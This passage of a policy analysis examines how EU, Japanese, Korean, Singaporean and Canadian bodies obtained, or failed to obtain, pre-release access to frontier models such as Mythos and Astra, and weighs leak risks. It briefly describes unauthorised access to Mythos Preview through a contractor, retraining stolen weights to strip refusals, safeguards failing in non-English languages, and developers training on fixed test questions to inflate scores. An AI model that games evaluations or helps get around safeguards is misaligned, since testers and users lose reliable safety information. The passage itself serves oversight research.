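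ENISA had received GPT-6 Astra by the same date, within about a week of its launch on 3 September. Regnier did not give the day, so OpenAI may have supplied the model slightly before launch, but neither side has claimed this. The public evidence shows only that ENISA got access around or soon after release.

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the AI Office the right to examine models. The Next Web presented the September tests as one of the first clear examples of the Act in practice, but said regulators' right to examine models came from Article 55, which sets out developers' duties. ENISA does not enforce the Act, and Regnier attributed the agency's access to Mythos to "constructive engagement", which sounds like a negotiated agreement rather than a legal demand.

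### Do fines make labs wary?

A lab has reason to be careful about giving a regulator early access, because early tests are meant to find flaws in unfinished models. UK AISI can only tell the lab about a flaw, but the AI Office might later treat the same flaw as evidence that the lab had neglected its duties. A lawyer could reasonably advise the lab to wait until the model is finished and the safeguards are in place.

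The Code and the Act include assurances meant to ease this worry. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and it promises confidentiality for what labs send. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. These assurances help a lab that submits a report on a finished model, but they do not clearly protect one that voluntarily shares a dangerous prototype.

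Anthropic's conduct partly fits this explanation. It eventually gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, which can't fine it under the Act, rather than to the AI Office, which had been asking for access since the spring. But ENISA specialises in cybersecurity, and the main risk from Mythos is cyber, so Anthropic might have preferred ENISA even if the AI Office had no power to fine anyone.

The BSI's treatment is harder to explain by fear of fines. The German agency does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models and had a strong practical interest in a new hacking tool, yet it got only conversations. OpenAI made its May offer to the Commission itself, less than three months before the Commission gained the power to fine the company. The offered model was finished, so OpenAI risked less than it would have with a prototype, but it evidently was not trying to avoid regulators.

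Labs also share unfinished models with the US government, which can punish them far more severely than the EU can. US CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary shut down Anthropic's two best models for 18 days in June. Anthropic had let US testers attack Fable 5 before its launch, and there is no sign that the company ended its testing agreement after the shutdown. But an American lab cannot escape American law by selling elsewhere, so it has more to gain from good relations with the US government. It can wait until launch to deal closely with the EU.

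ENISA's access improved after 2 August, when the threat of fines became real. If fines were the main deterrent, access should have worsened. This is an imperfect test, because ENISA cannot impose fines and the access was to finished models. The AI Office had no early access to lose, so nobody can tell whether its new powers discouraged labs from offering it. Fear of fines remains a plausible reason for keeping prototypes from the AI Office, but it does not explain the wider exclusion of European agencies in April.

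### Does the European market make labs cooperate?

The opposite argument is that labs want to sell in Europe and will cooperate with any regulator that can stop them. In May, Regnier told reporters that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". The office sent labs its first binding requests for information in late August. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 about two weeks later, after months of talks.

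The timing suggests that the EU's legal powers may have helped secure access, but Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access in June, two months before those powers began. It may have done so because it expected to be subject to them in August, because European politicians were criticising it, or because it had always meant to add foreign defenders once the first partners had used the model. The Commission has not said whether its pressure was decisive.

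OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to the same law and had signed the same Code, yet ENISA waited about a week for OpenAI's model and three months for Anthropic's. The law alone can't explain that gap. The companies' release plans explain it better. OpenAI was launching Astra, while Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to approved partners since June. A company about to sell a model widely has more reason to satisfy a market regulator than one holding its model back. In May, officials were also complaining about Anthropic by name, so OpenAI could gain from the comparison.

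The timing of American restrictions doesn't fully fit either explanation. Anthropic excluded European agencies in April, two months before the export directive and the executive order, so neither measure can have caused that exclusion. American officials may have expressed a view informally, but there is no public evidence of it. In June the directive overrode whatever influence the EU had, and CEPS complained that Washington had closed the queue for Mythos overnight and that Europe had no say.

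Mythos 5.1 is a better test, because Anthropic restricted it to American organisations a month after the EU's powers came into force. The threat of fines did not get the EU access to the latest model. But UK AISI, which can't fine anyone, was also excluded, so fear of regulators was not the reason. The US government's wishes are a simpler explanation for both exclusions.

Past enforcement suggests that the EU's influence could grow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, then against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. If AI labs respond the same way, the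 Commission may be able to shorten ENISA's three-month wait when the next restricted model comes out.

The Commission would still be getting a finished model. Market power works best on a company with a product to sell, and a half-trained model isn't ready to sell. The Commission could change this by telling labs that early cooperation will bring fewer questions at launch. It already promises something similar to signatories of the Code, who can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than non-signatories such as Meta. There is no public sign that it has extended the offer to voluntary tests before release.

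### Could the AI Office make use of a model?

A right to inspect a model is of little use without people who can test it. In April 2026 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including a safety unit, but most of its work is not model testing. It began enforcement in August with a team of 36, according to The Next Web. UK AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

The AI Office has been slow to hire. In autumn 2025 several senior posts were empty, and The Decoder reports that the EU's rigid pay scales and months of internal procedure drove candidates to other jobs. The British institute can pay above standard rates. Some AI Office officials told Politico in the spring that the office had too few people, and too little standing within the Commission, to respond to a major crisis.

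The office's duties have also grown. The EU's recent revision of the AI Act kept the office's powers over general-purpose models, but the version under negotiation in May would also have made it the sole supervisor of many AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI systems inside the largest online platforms. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

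The AI Office has no public record of testing comparable to UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview or its Zero Energy range. The Decoder saw the main lesson of April as Europe's lack of an institution that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level, even though Anthropic had signed the Code and was willing to talk. CEPS likewise wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber skills itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

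A lack of skill may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason. Labs told British officials in 2024 that they cared about how long tests took and what they involved, and the AI Office could not point to a similar set of tests. But the BSI, an established cybersecurity agency, got no further than conversations in April, and ENISA's staff presumably did not become much better at testing models between the offer in June and their access in September.

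The AI Office can bring in outside experts, either from the scientific panel or through a public call. The July rules also let it keep a standing list and choose from it without a new selection each time. Finding suitable people may be difficult, because those who know frontier models best have often worked for the labs. The Commission must consider any contract an expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check the expert's security, and the lab can object. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November, might have to explain its relationship with OpenAI before it could evaluate a model for the Commission.

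These checks make the results more credible, but they take time. The AI Office could build its tests in advance, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy, and try them on models with public weights. It would then be ready if a lab offered early access, and could start soon after launch if none did.

ENISA faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. It is not a large agency, and in September it had two advanced cyber models to test at once. If it found something serious, it could warn the AI Office, which could open its own evaluation or ask the Commission to act, but neither body has publicly described such a procedure.

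### Mistral and the French institute

Europe has few developers of its own that could give its institutes an easier start. The best known is Mistral, which has signed the Code. It must therefore send the AI Office the same reports as the American labs for any model with systemic risk, and it can choose its own outside evaluators.

France set up INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and safety, in early 2025. Neither Mistral nor the French government appears to have announced an agreement for INESIA to test Mistral's models before release, though they may cooperate privately. Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, so French and EU testers can examine those after launch without asking the company for access.

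An early test of a Mistral model would help distinguish between the possible causes. American export controls would not prevent it, and a French company has less reason than Anthropic to worry about Washington's reaction. If Mistral gave unfinished models to INESIA but refused them to the AI Office, fear of fines would be a much more convincing explanation. If it gave them to both, that would suggest American policy and the habits of American labs had been the larger obstacle.

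## What Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada have obtained

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada are allies or close partners of the United States, and their AI institutes, unlike the EU's AI Office, are not regulators. Yet there is no public evidence that any of these institutes has tested an American frontier model before release.

The institutes and their governments have signed several agreements with developers, most of them in the spring and early summer of 2026:

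| Date | Parties | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Canada's institute and Cohere | Collaborate on safety research and testing |
| 29 October 2025 | Japan's institute and Anthropic | Exchange information on evaluation methods |
| 27 April 2026 | Korea's science ministry and Google DeepMind | Work together on science, skills and safety research |
| 29 May 2026 | Japan's institute and OpenAI | Exchange views on evaluation and cybersecurity |
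| 12 June 2026 | Singapore's media and technology authority and Microsoft | Study how governments could get access to frontier models for testing |
| 16 June 2026 | Korea's institute and OpenAI | Share evaluation methods and develop Korean-language tests |
| About 17 June 2026 | Korea's science ministry and Anthropic | Cooperate on safety evaluations and cybersecurity |

The published accounts of these seven agreements contain no explicit promise of early access like the one OpenAI and Anthropic made to the American institute in 2024. A lab can still share models without a written promise, as Anthropic did with UK AISI that year.

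### Japan

The Japanese institute's first agreement with an American lab was about how companies test their own models. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), it and Anthropic would exchange "information and best practices on methods for companies to evaluate" the abilities, limits and risks of AI models. They would also keep discussing trends in the technology and support work on tests that several countries could use. An institute that learns how Anthropic runs its tests can read the company's system cards more critically and design better tests of its own, but it still has to wait for the model's release.

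The May 2026 memorandum between OpenAI and Japan AISI commits them to less. Its stated aim is to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes an agreement to "exchange views" on the safety concerns of particular industries, share insights on methods and keep up a dialogue. Neither summary contains a promise of early access to models, or of any access beyond what an ordinary customer has.

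Japan got access to an advanced model through finance officials rather than its AI institute. On 12 May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access to Claude Mythos. Katayama announced this on 22 May and said access would come within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026). The same day, the Financial Services Agency, which supervises Japan's banks, urged their top managers to treat such models as an issue for the whole company. It wanted banks to keep the option of shutting down systems themselves if their defences could not stop an attack.

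Japan gained access on 2 June, when Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The National Cybersecurity Office was to work with companies to repair vulnerable software. Japan counts 15 industries, including electricity and water, as critical infrastructure at high risk of attack, but the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had access.

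The AI Safety Institute does not appear in either account. Officials may have consulted it privately, but people from the finance ministry, the cybersecurity office and the digital ministry announced and organised the access. The model they received was already in restricted release, and Anthropic had supplied it to its first American partners eight weeks earlier. "Early access" in Jiji's headline meant access before the general public.

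Bessent's role is harder to interpret. He may have persuaded Anthropic to include Japan, approved a list the company had drawn up, or passed on news of an expansion already under way. Jiji reported only that he had informed Katayama of the plans. In mid-May the US government had no formal scheme for deciding who received such models. On the day Anthropic widened access, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury a leading role. The conversation shows that a member of the US cabinet knew about a company's plans for foreign customers three weeks before the company announced them, and was willing to tell another government.

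A finance ministry was also a natural partner for the Treasury, because banks run old, complicated software and a successful attack on one could spread quickly to others. Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, gave a more political explanation when he welcomed the wider access for "like-minded nations". Anthropic has not publicly confirmed either explanation.

Japan's later requests have also been about cyber defence. In November 2026 the country planned to ask American AI companies for early information about software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. With that information, a government can start fixing flaws without having the model that found them. For a defender this may be nearly as useful as access to the model, but it would not let Japan's institute check whether the model is safe.

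### Korea

Korea has signed more of these agreements than the other three countries, and its government has also said most clearly that its institute does not test models before release. According to the science ministry, the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by early August 2026, some for offensive cyber skills, but none before its release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) adds that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for the government to receive and inspect unreleased models.

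By then, all three large labs had promised to cooperate. In April, when Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, visited Seoul, the company promised to work with the institute "on research and best practices", according to *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026). Most of the announcement was about giving Korean scientists the company's research tools and opening an AI campus in its Seoul offices. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Hassabis also called on countries such as Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore to develop safety measures together. Only the British institute is publicly known to test Google DeepMind's newest models.

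OpenAI made its June agreement with the institute itself. DigitalToday reported that the two sides would share methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields and exchange technical information for tests suited to the Korean language and Korean society. They left specific tasks and the schedule to later talks between their staff. Those talks could in principle have led to early testing, but about seven weeks later the ministry reported that none had taken place.

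The agreement with Anthropic, signed at about the same time, comes closest to a promise of testing. Under it, the institute and the company would cooperate on safety evaluations of models and of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They planned to try to provoke dangerous behaviour in such agents and to assess how people might misuse a model in Korean, DigitalToday reported. The published account does not specify when in a model's development the institute would test it, and the institute could do all of this with a model already on sale.

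Like Japan, Korea sought information for cyber defence. On 11 May the ministry met Anthropic's head of global policy, and its main request was that the company share information about software vulnerabilities before disclosing them publicly. According to DigitalToday, the AI Safety Institute was one of seven Korean bodies at the meeting, along with the ministry, the foreign ministry, the National Intelligence Service, two financial bodies and the internet security agency. The public record does not show Japan's institute taking part in that country's cyber talks.

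Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but officials had not used it to set up advance inspections by the time of the ministry's August statement. The Act provides for a national strategy, a presidential committee and an AI Safety Institute, according to the OECD. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the institute's job under the Act as researching and analysing safety risks and cooperating with others. The ministry did not answer when Money Today asked whether it would introduce an American-style system.

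Korea could still set up a routine for early testing without legislation, as Britain did.

The Korean case also shows that American policy is not the only obstacle. The institute's 42 evaluations included models from Korean companies, which don't need Washington's permission to share their work with their own government. In December 2025 the institute published its first safety evaluation, of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* reports that the institute used its own testing tools. If the institute had wanted to practise testing before release, a domestic developer would have been the easiest place to start.

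The government has considerable influence over those developers because it pays for much of their computing. Its national model project began in June 2025 and aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. By September 2026 officials had reduced the number of teams from five to three (LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage) and had eliminated Naver and Kakao, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

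In October the government announced a larger project worth 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion. It plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips and the rest on training data, and participating companies must match its investment (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Ministers could make early testing by the institute a condition of this money, but they have not publicly proposed doing so.

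Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada have been more interested in building models than in testing them since June, when the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Within two days, Korean commentary was calling for the country to develop its own model and use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage (Nam, 2026, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*). Korean factories make parts that American AI companies need, which gives Korea leverage that Canada and Singapore mostly lack. There is no sign that Korea has used this leverage to ask for unreleased models.

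The institute's secrecy may also have held it back. It kept most of its results private after opening in November 2024, and decided only in June 2026 to publish them gradually (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). Labs therefore had little published work by which to judge Korean testers. In August the ministry claimed that Korea led other countries in publishing evaluations, and that Japan, Singapore and Canada had published none of commercial models. But it credited Britain with only two joint projects with the United States, and omitted the results on Mythos Preview that UK AISI had already published on its own. The ministry's claim also covered only published evaluations, so it does not show what the other institutes had tested in private.

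### Singapore

Of the four countries, Singapore has the agreement that deals most directly with access for testing, but it provides only for studying such access. On 12 June 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) signed a memorandum with Microsoft on joint research, information sharing and a policy framework for trusted access, according to Malay Mail (2026). IMDA, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and Microsoft would "explore a framework" for how governments and infrastructure operators could responsibly get access to frontier models for purposes such as safety and security testing. TechNode Global reports that they would also write a white paper on what those users need and the policy questions facing model suppliers.

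Singapore's project with Microsoft was a response to worries about Mythos Preview, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). Microsoft did not make Mythos and cannot grant access to it, so the framework could at most give Singapore a set of terms that other labs might accept.

About five weeks earlier, Microsoft had announced agreements for US CAISI and UK AISI to test its models, but it agreed with Singapore's institute to study the question. Its general attitude to government testing therefore cannot explain the difference. The American and British institutes had teams and tests ready, whereas Singapore's grew out of a university research centre that works on trust in digital technology. IMDA and the National Research Foundation provide that centre's public funding (IMDA, 2026). Microsoft might also have expected officials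 in Washington to object, but neither side has mentioned this.

Singapore's dealings with the larger labs have been mostly commercial. The Economic Development Board says that OpenAI's programme there includes a training course for mid-career engineers and access to its coding tool, Codex, for technology workers, and that Google has worked with three government agencies on a shared environment for trying out AI agents. These projects help people use products safely and may teach officials a good deal about how agents behave, but they do not give Singapore's AI institute access to models before release.

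Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a testing agreement with Singapore's institute. When OpenAI signed a memorandum with Korea in mid-June, DigitalToday counted it as the company's fourth with a national AI safety institute, after those with the United States, Britain and Japan. The count does not include Singapore or Canada.

The Singaporean government seems to regard this as tolerable. After the June directive, Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how Singapore would protect its access to frontier models from further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it could accept being. The digital ministry replied in writing that such models were useful for advanced research and cybersecurity but made up "a small proportion of AI demand" (MDDI, 2026). It expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and planned to spread its risk by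 dealing with several providers. The ministry gave no figure for an acceptable lag.

Having several suppliers makes sense for a country that mainly wants to use AI, because a ministry that can choose among several good models does not depend on any one of them. It helps a safety institute less, because the model the institute most needs to examine may be the one its government cannot get.

### Canada

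Canada's institute has seen internal documents from OpenAI, a kind of access the other three institutes have not publicly claimed. It got this access because of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the attacker had got around the ban with a second account.

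The Canadian government demanded an explanation from OpenAI. On 26 February the company wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, promising a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March. OpenAI then agreed to provide a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, and Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

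On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, but he did not define the word. After the March meeting the government had spoken of examining the company's "model", but *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) does not report that the institute received one. Its staff probably saw the company's procedures for spotting dangerous users and deciding when to call the police. Those procedures are also safeguards, and an outsider could not judge them by typing questions into ChatGPT. But they belong to a product that was already in use, and reviewing them is very different from testing a new model's abilities.

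The episode suggests that a government without legal power over a lab can still get a lot from it by threatening to pass a law. Solomon said he had told OpenAI's representatives that all options were on the table and that they must protect children "or the hammer comes down". Canada was preparing a bill on online harms, though he did not say directly whether it would cover chatbots. The pressure worked because the harm had happened in Canada and the public was angry. Such pressure would be hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the lab has used.

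Canada, like Japan, got access to Mythos on 2 June without going through its AI institute. Solomon confirmed that the government was using the model through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. Anthropic limited participants to organisations responsible for national security or for critical infrastructure such as power, water and healthcare, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. A cyber agency easily met that condition, but a research institute did not obviously meet it.

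The programme was meant to give defenders time. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that earlier partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic expected other developers to offer equally powerful models within six to twelve months. Canadian defenders joined eight weeks after the first American partners, so their head start was shorter but still useful.

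The American directive came ten days later, though it did not name Mythos Preview, so Canada could presumably keep using that version. Fortune (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from foreign organisations, which must have included the Canadian and Japanese agencies that had received the first version in June.

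Canada has its own developer, Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. The institute's memorandum with Cohere is part of its effort to build partnerships for "AI safety research and testing", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The briefing does not specify whether the testing would happen before release, and neither side appears to have published a result. As with Korea's companies, export controls on American models would not prevent such testing.

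The institute has also signed agreements with its counterparts abroad. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) dates from March. In July the institute agreed with Korea's institute to exchange information on risks, methods and tools, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

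Canada's agreement with Britain could matter most for access, because UK AISI has seen unreleased models. On 13 October the two countries renewed their partnership and promised to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the copy of the statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Canada may therefore learn what British testers found without receiving the model, if UK AISI's terms with the labs allow it to pass the findings on.

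In November Canada joined five other governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) notes that Google, Meta and the American government had not signed and that nobody had explained how the promises would be enforced. Canada's institute could cite the declaration when it next asks for access to a model, but a lab could keep its promise by giving access to a different tester.

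### Which differences match the access

None of the four institutes is known to have tested an American model before release, so the differences between them cannot explain their apparent lack of access. The explanation has to be something the four have in common with each other but not with UK AISI. Their differences are more useful for explaining why some governments got Mythos and why some institutes have more agreements than others.

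The weakness the four institutes share could be a lack of money. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or 10 million a year, less than a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget. Comparable budget figures for the other three institutes, and staff figures for all four, are hard to find. But the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic despite having a small budget.

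How an institute spends its money probably matters more. Canada's institute funds research by others, through a national research charity and the National Research Council. By late 2025 this funding covered ten small grants, two larger research networks and 13 government projects, on subjects such as deepfakes, robots and the risks of AI agents. Much of this is valuable science, but it doesn't give OpenAI a team that can attack a new model for four days and list its flaws. Korea's institute has completed 42 evaluations and looks more like a testing body, but it had published very little before mid-2026.

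These institutes do not differ from UK AISI in legal power, and having domestic developers has not helped them much. Korea has several developers and Canada has Cohere, but neither country has publicly used them to establish testing before release.

Market size predicts which institutes have memoranda with labs better than it predicts which ones test models. Japan and Korea, large markets where Anthropic has opened offices, have safety agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. When Anthropic signed in Korea, one of its executives called the country one of the company's most important markets in Asia-Pacific. A lab that is opening an office has good commercial reasons to appear beside a minister and promise to share best practices, and doing so takes little effort. Singapore fits this pattern less well, because OpenAI has invested there without signing a similar agreement with the country's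 institute.

Anthropic gave Mythos to cyber defenders. The Canadian and Japanese governments got the model on the same day, although only Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, so access did not require membership of that alliance. Anthropic offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency at around the same time. The bodies involved in all three cases protect networks and are in countries friendly to the United States. The quality of a country's AI institute seems to have played no part.

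A strong cyber agency may help a country get a restricted model without helping its AI institute. Governments could change this by having the two work together, as Britain does when its National Cyber Security Centre helps UK AISI design tests. An AI institute that borrowed its country's cyber specialists would have more to offer a lab, and might also get to study the model those specialists had already received.

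### Would more institutes only repeat the same tests?

Labs could object that admitting four more institutes would take up more of their time, as Nick Clegg did for Meta in 2024. UK AISI's Zero Energy test took four days. Giving four more institutes four days each, one after another, would take 16 days, and most launch schedules have little room for that. The institutes could test at the same time, but the lab's engineers would then have to answer four sets of questions at once.

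For some dangers, the extra work would add little. A model that can break into a company's network can do so whichever language its user speaks, since the computers are much the same. If UK AISI has found that a model can do this, a Japanese test will probably confirm it. A second institute's test has some value, as the tests of o1 showed, but a sixth would probably add much less.

The case for local testers is stronger for safeguards. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean, because its developer trained and tested the refusal mostly in English. A filter that looks for particular phrases might miss slang, dialect or a local name for a drug. British testers could translate their questions, but the translations might not contain the expressions a Korean criminal would use. The Korean government's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic both include work on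 the Korean language, so both labs at least accept that there is something to study.

Laws and customs also differ between countries. On 14 October 2026 the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a Japanese public research body separate from Japan's AI Safety Institute, announced plans with two companies, Sakura Internet and Preferred Networks, to put a new testing platform into use. One of their worries is that foreign models could spread through Japan before anyone has properly checked their safety there, according to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026).

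NICT's platform writes new test questions automatically, because a developer can train its model on a fixed list of questions and get a good score without making the model safer. One part of the platform generates risky requests in Japanese and judges whether the answers are abusive or would encourage crime, with reasons. Another compares a model's answers with large numbers of web pages to find statements that may be false or biased. For this, NICT can use about 20 years of Japanese web data, which neither the American nor the British institute is likely to have.

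Canada has shown a different kind of language expertise, because its many immigrant communities allow it to test languages far beyond its official ones. Its institute contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual exercise with other institutes, and it funds research on how AI models treat speakers of minority dialects.

All this makes it plausible that more institutes would find new problems, but there is little public proof. Mynavi News describes what the Japanese platform can detect but does not report a dangerous failure that English-language testers had missed. The Korean institute may have found such failures among its 42 models, but it kept most of its results private. A lab that doubts the value of local testing could fairly ask for an example.

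The institutes could find failures in their own languages without early access. They can buy ordinary access to a model on the day it launches, run the same dangerous requests in English and in their own language, and compare how often it refuses. If a model refused 98 of 100 requests in English but only 80 in Korean, UK AISI's English tests would not have revealed the 18 extra failures, which the lab could often correct with a better filter. Sakura Internet plans something similar when it tries the new platform on the Japanese and foreign models it hosts.

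Testing after launch leaves users exposed until the lab fixes the problems. A lab could reduce that risk with little effort by giving a local institute the nearly finished model for a few days, with its normal safeguards on, only for tests in that institute's language. The lab would not have to reveal how the safeguards work or supply an unprotected version, and the institute would not repeat the British cyber tests. No lab has announced such an arrangement. Anthropic could easily try it under its agreement with Korea, which already covers misuse in Korean.

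## How leak risk and rivalry with China limit access

Each additional institute that tests an unreleased model increases the risk that the model's secrets will leak. A lab may trust the testers but doubt the security of their computers or contractors. US officials also worry that any leaked secrets will reach China, whose developers are the American labs' closest rivals.

### What could escape from a test

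The most damaging leak would be of the model's weights. A thief who copied them could run the model on private computers, where the developer could not monitor its use, ban accounts or withdraw the model. The thief could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these as permanent consequences of deliberately publishing weights, and theft would have the same consequences.

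Knowledge about a model can leak even if no files do. A rival that learned how well an unreleased model could hack would know that such skill was achievable, and roughly how far behind its own models were. Such leaks are hard to prevent because testers have to know the results to report them. But the information loses most of its value on launch day, when labs usually publish many of the scores themselves.

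An institute that tests a model's safeguards may find many ways around them. If those findings leaked before the lab fixed the weaknesses, attackers could use them to misuse the model.

A cyber model may also find flaws in real software that the software's makers don't know about. If a list of these flaws leaked, it would harm the software's users, and the lab could not fix the flaws. An institute can reduce this risk by testing the model's hacking skill on a simulated network, as UK AISI does.

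### How the form of access changes the exposure

Testers with remote access send requests to a model that runs on the lab's computers. The weights stay there, and the lab can record the requests and cut off a suspicious account. But someone who steals or borrows a login can use the model until the lab notices.

In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg. They guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. Fortune's account does not describe any theft of weights.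 No government tester was involved, so a lab that turned away every foreign institute would still be exposed through its own suppliers.

A secure government site can keep the model off the internet and let testers ask classified questions, but the lab may no longer see what the testers do. If the site holds its own copy of the weights, a spy or a dishonest employee there could steal them. If the site is only a secure room connected to the lab's servers, the weights are about as safe as in ordinary remote use.

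If an institute keeps a copy of the weights on its own computers, the lab depends entirely on that institute's defences and can't reliably take the copy back.

### Security conditions for testers

The security conditions governments have published are mostly general. Executive Order 14409 provides for future rules on cybersecurity and insider risk, and the EU requires good security from outside evaluators. ENISA had to agree on a secure arrangement with Anthropic before it could use Mythos.

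The American scheme would reportedly log testers' use of a model, while the EU's July rules let the Commission make a lab switch off its own logs. A regulator has good reason to hide its questions from the company it is checking, but a lab would also use those logs to notice a stolen login.

In her RUSI commentary, Hurel accepts that vetting experts and controlling where they work are reasonable grounds for giving some outsiders more access than others. But she describes the labs' access standards as fragmented and ad hoc. An institute in Tokyo or Ottawa therefore can't easily tell which security measures would satisfy a lab, or whether paying for a secure site would get it access to a model.

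### When is another tester worth the risk?

An invented example shows how the risks and benefits change as a lab adds testers. Suppose each tester independently has a 2% chance of leaking something important. With n testers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^n. Suppose also that the model has one dangerous flaw, and that each tester independently has a 50% chance of finding it.

| Number of testers | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Percentage points the last tester adds to the chance of finding it |
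|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 4% | 75% | 25 |
| 3 | 6% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 6 | 11% | 98.4% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 18% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Each new tester adds nearly two percentage points to the risk of a leak but provides half as much benefit as the previous tester. If a leak and a missed flaw were equally harmful, the lab should stop at five testers, because the sixth adds 1.8 points of risk for 1.6 points of benefit. It should stop sooner if a leak would expose the weights. The lab's own staff and private firms also count as testers, so if two such teams have already looked for the flaw, the first government institute adds only 12.5 points of benefit.

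Real testers' leak risks are not independent. If all ten share a login system and a leak can come only from a fault in it, the total risk stays at 2%, though one break-in would expose everyone's work. If they send each other their reports, each report is stored on more computers and the total risk could rise above 18%.

The benefit of adding an institute also depends on how its tests differ from the others'. Institutes that run the same software and ask the same questions tend to miss the same flaws, and one that exactly copied another's tests would add nothing. An institute with different skills can add much more than the table shows. If a flaw appears only in Korean and nobody else tests in Korean, a Korean institute adds the full 50 points even if it is the tenth to test the model.

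Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in June 2026. If each of 150 users had a 2% chance of causing a leak (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%, and one more user would add only a tenth of a percentage point. Leak risk is therefore a weak reason to refuse a national institute a model that companies in more than 15 countries already use, but a much better reason to limit an unreleased version without safeguards to two or three testers.

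### Why American labs exclude China

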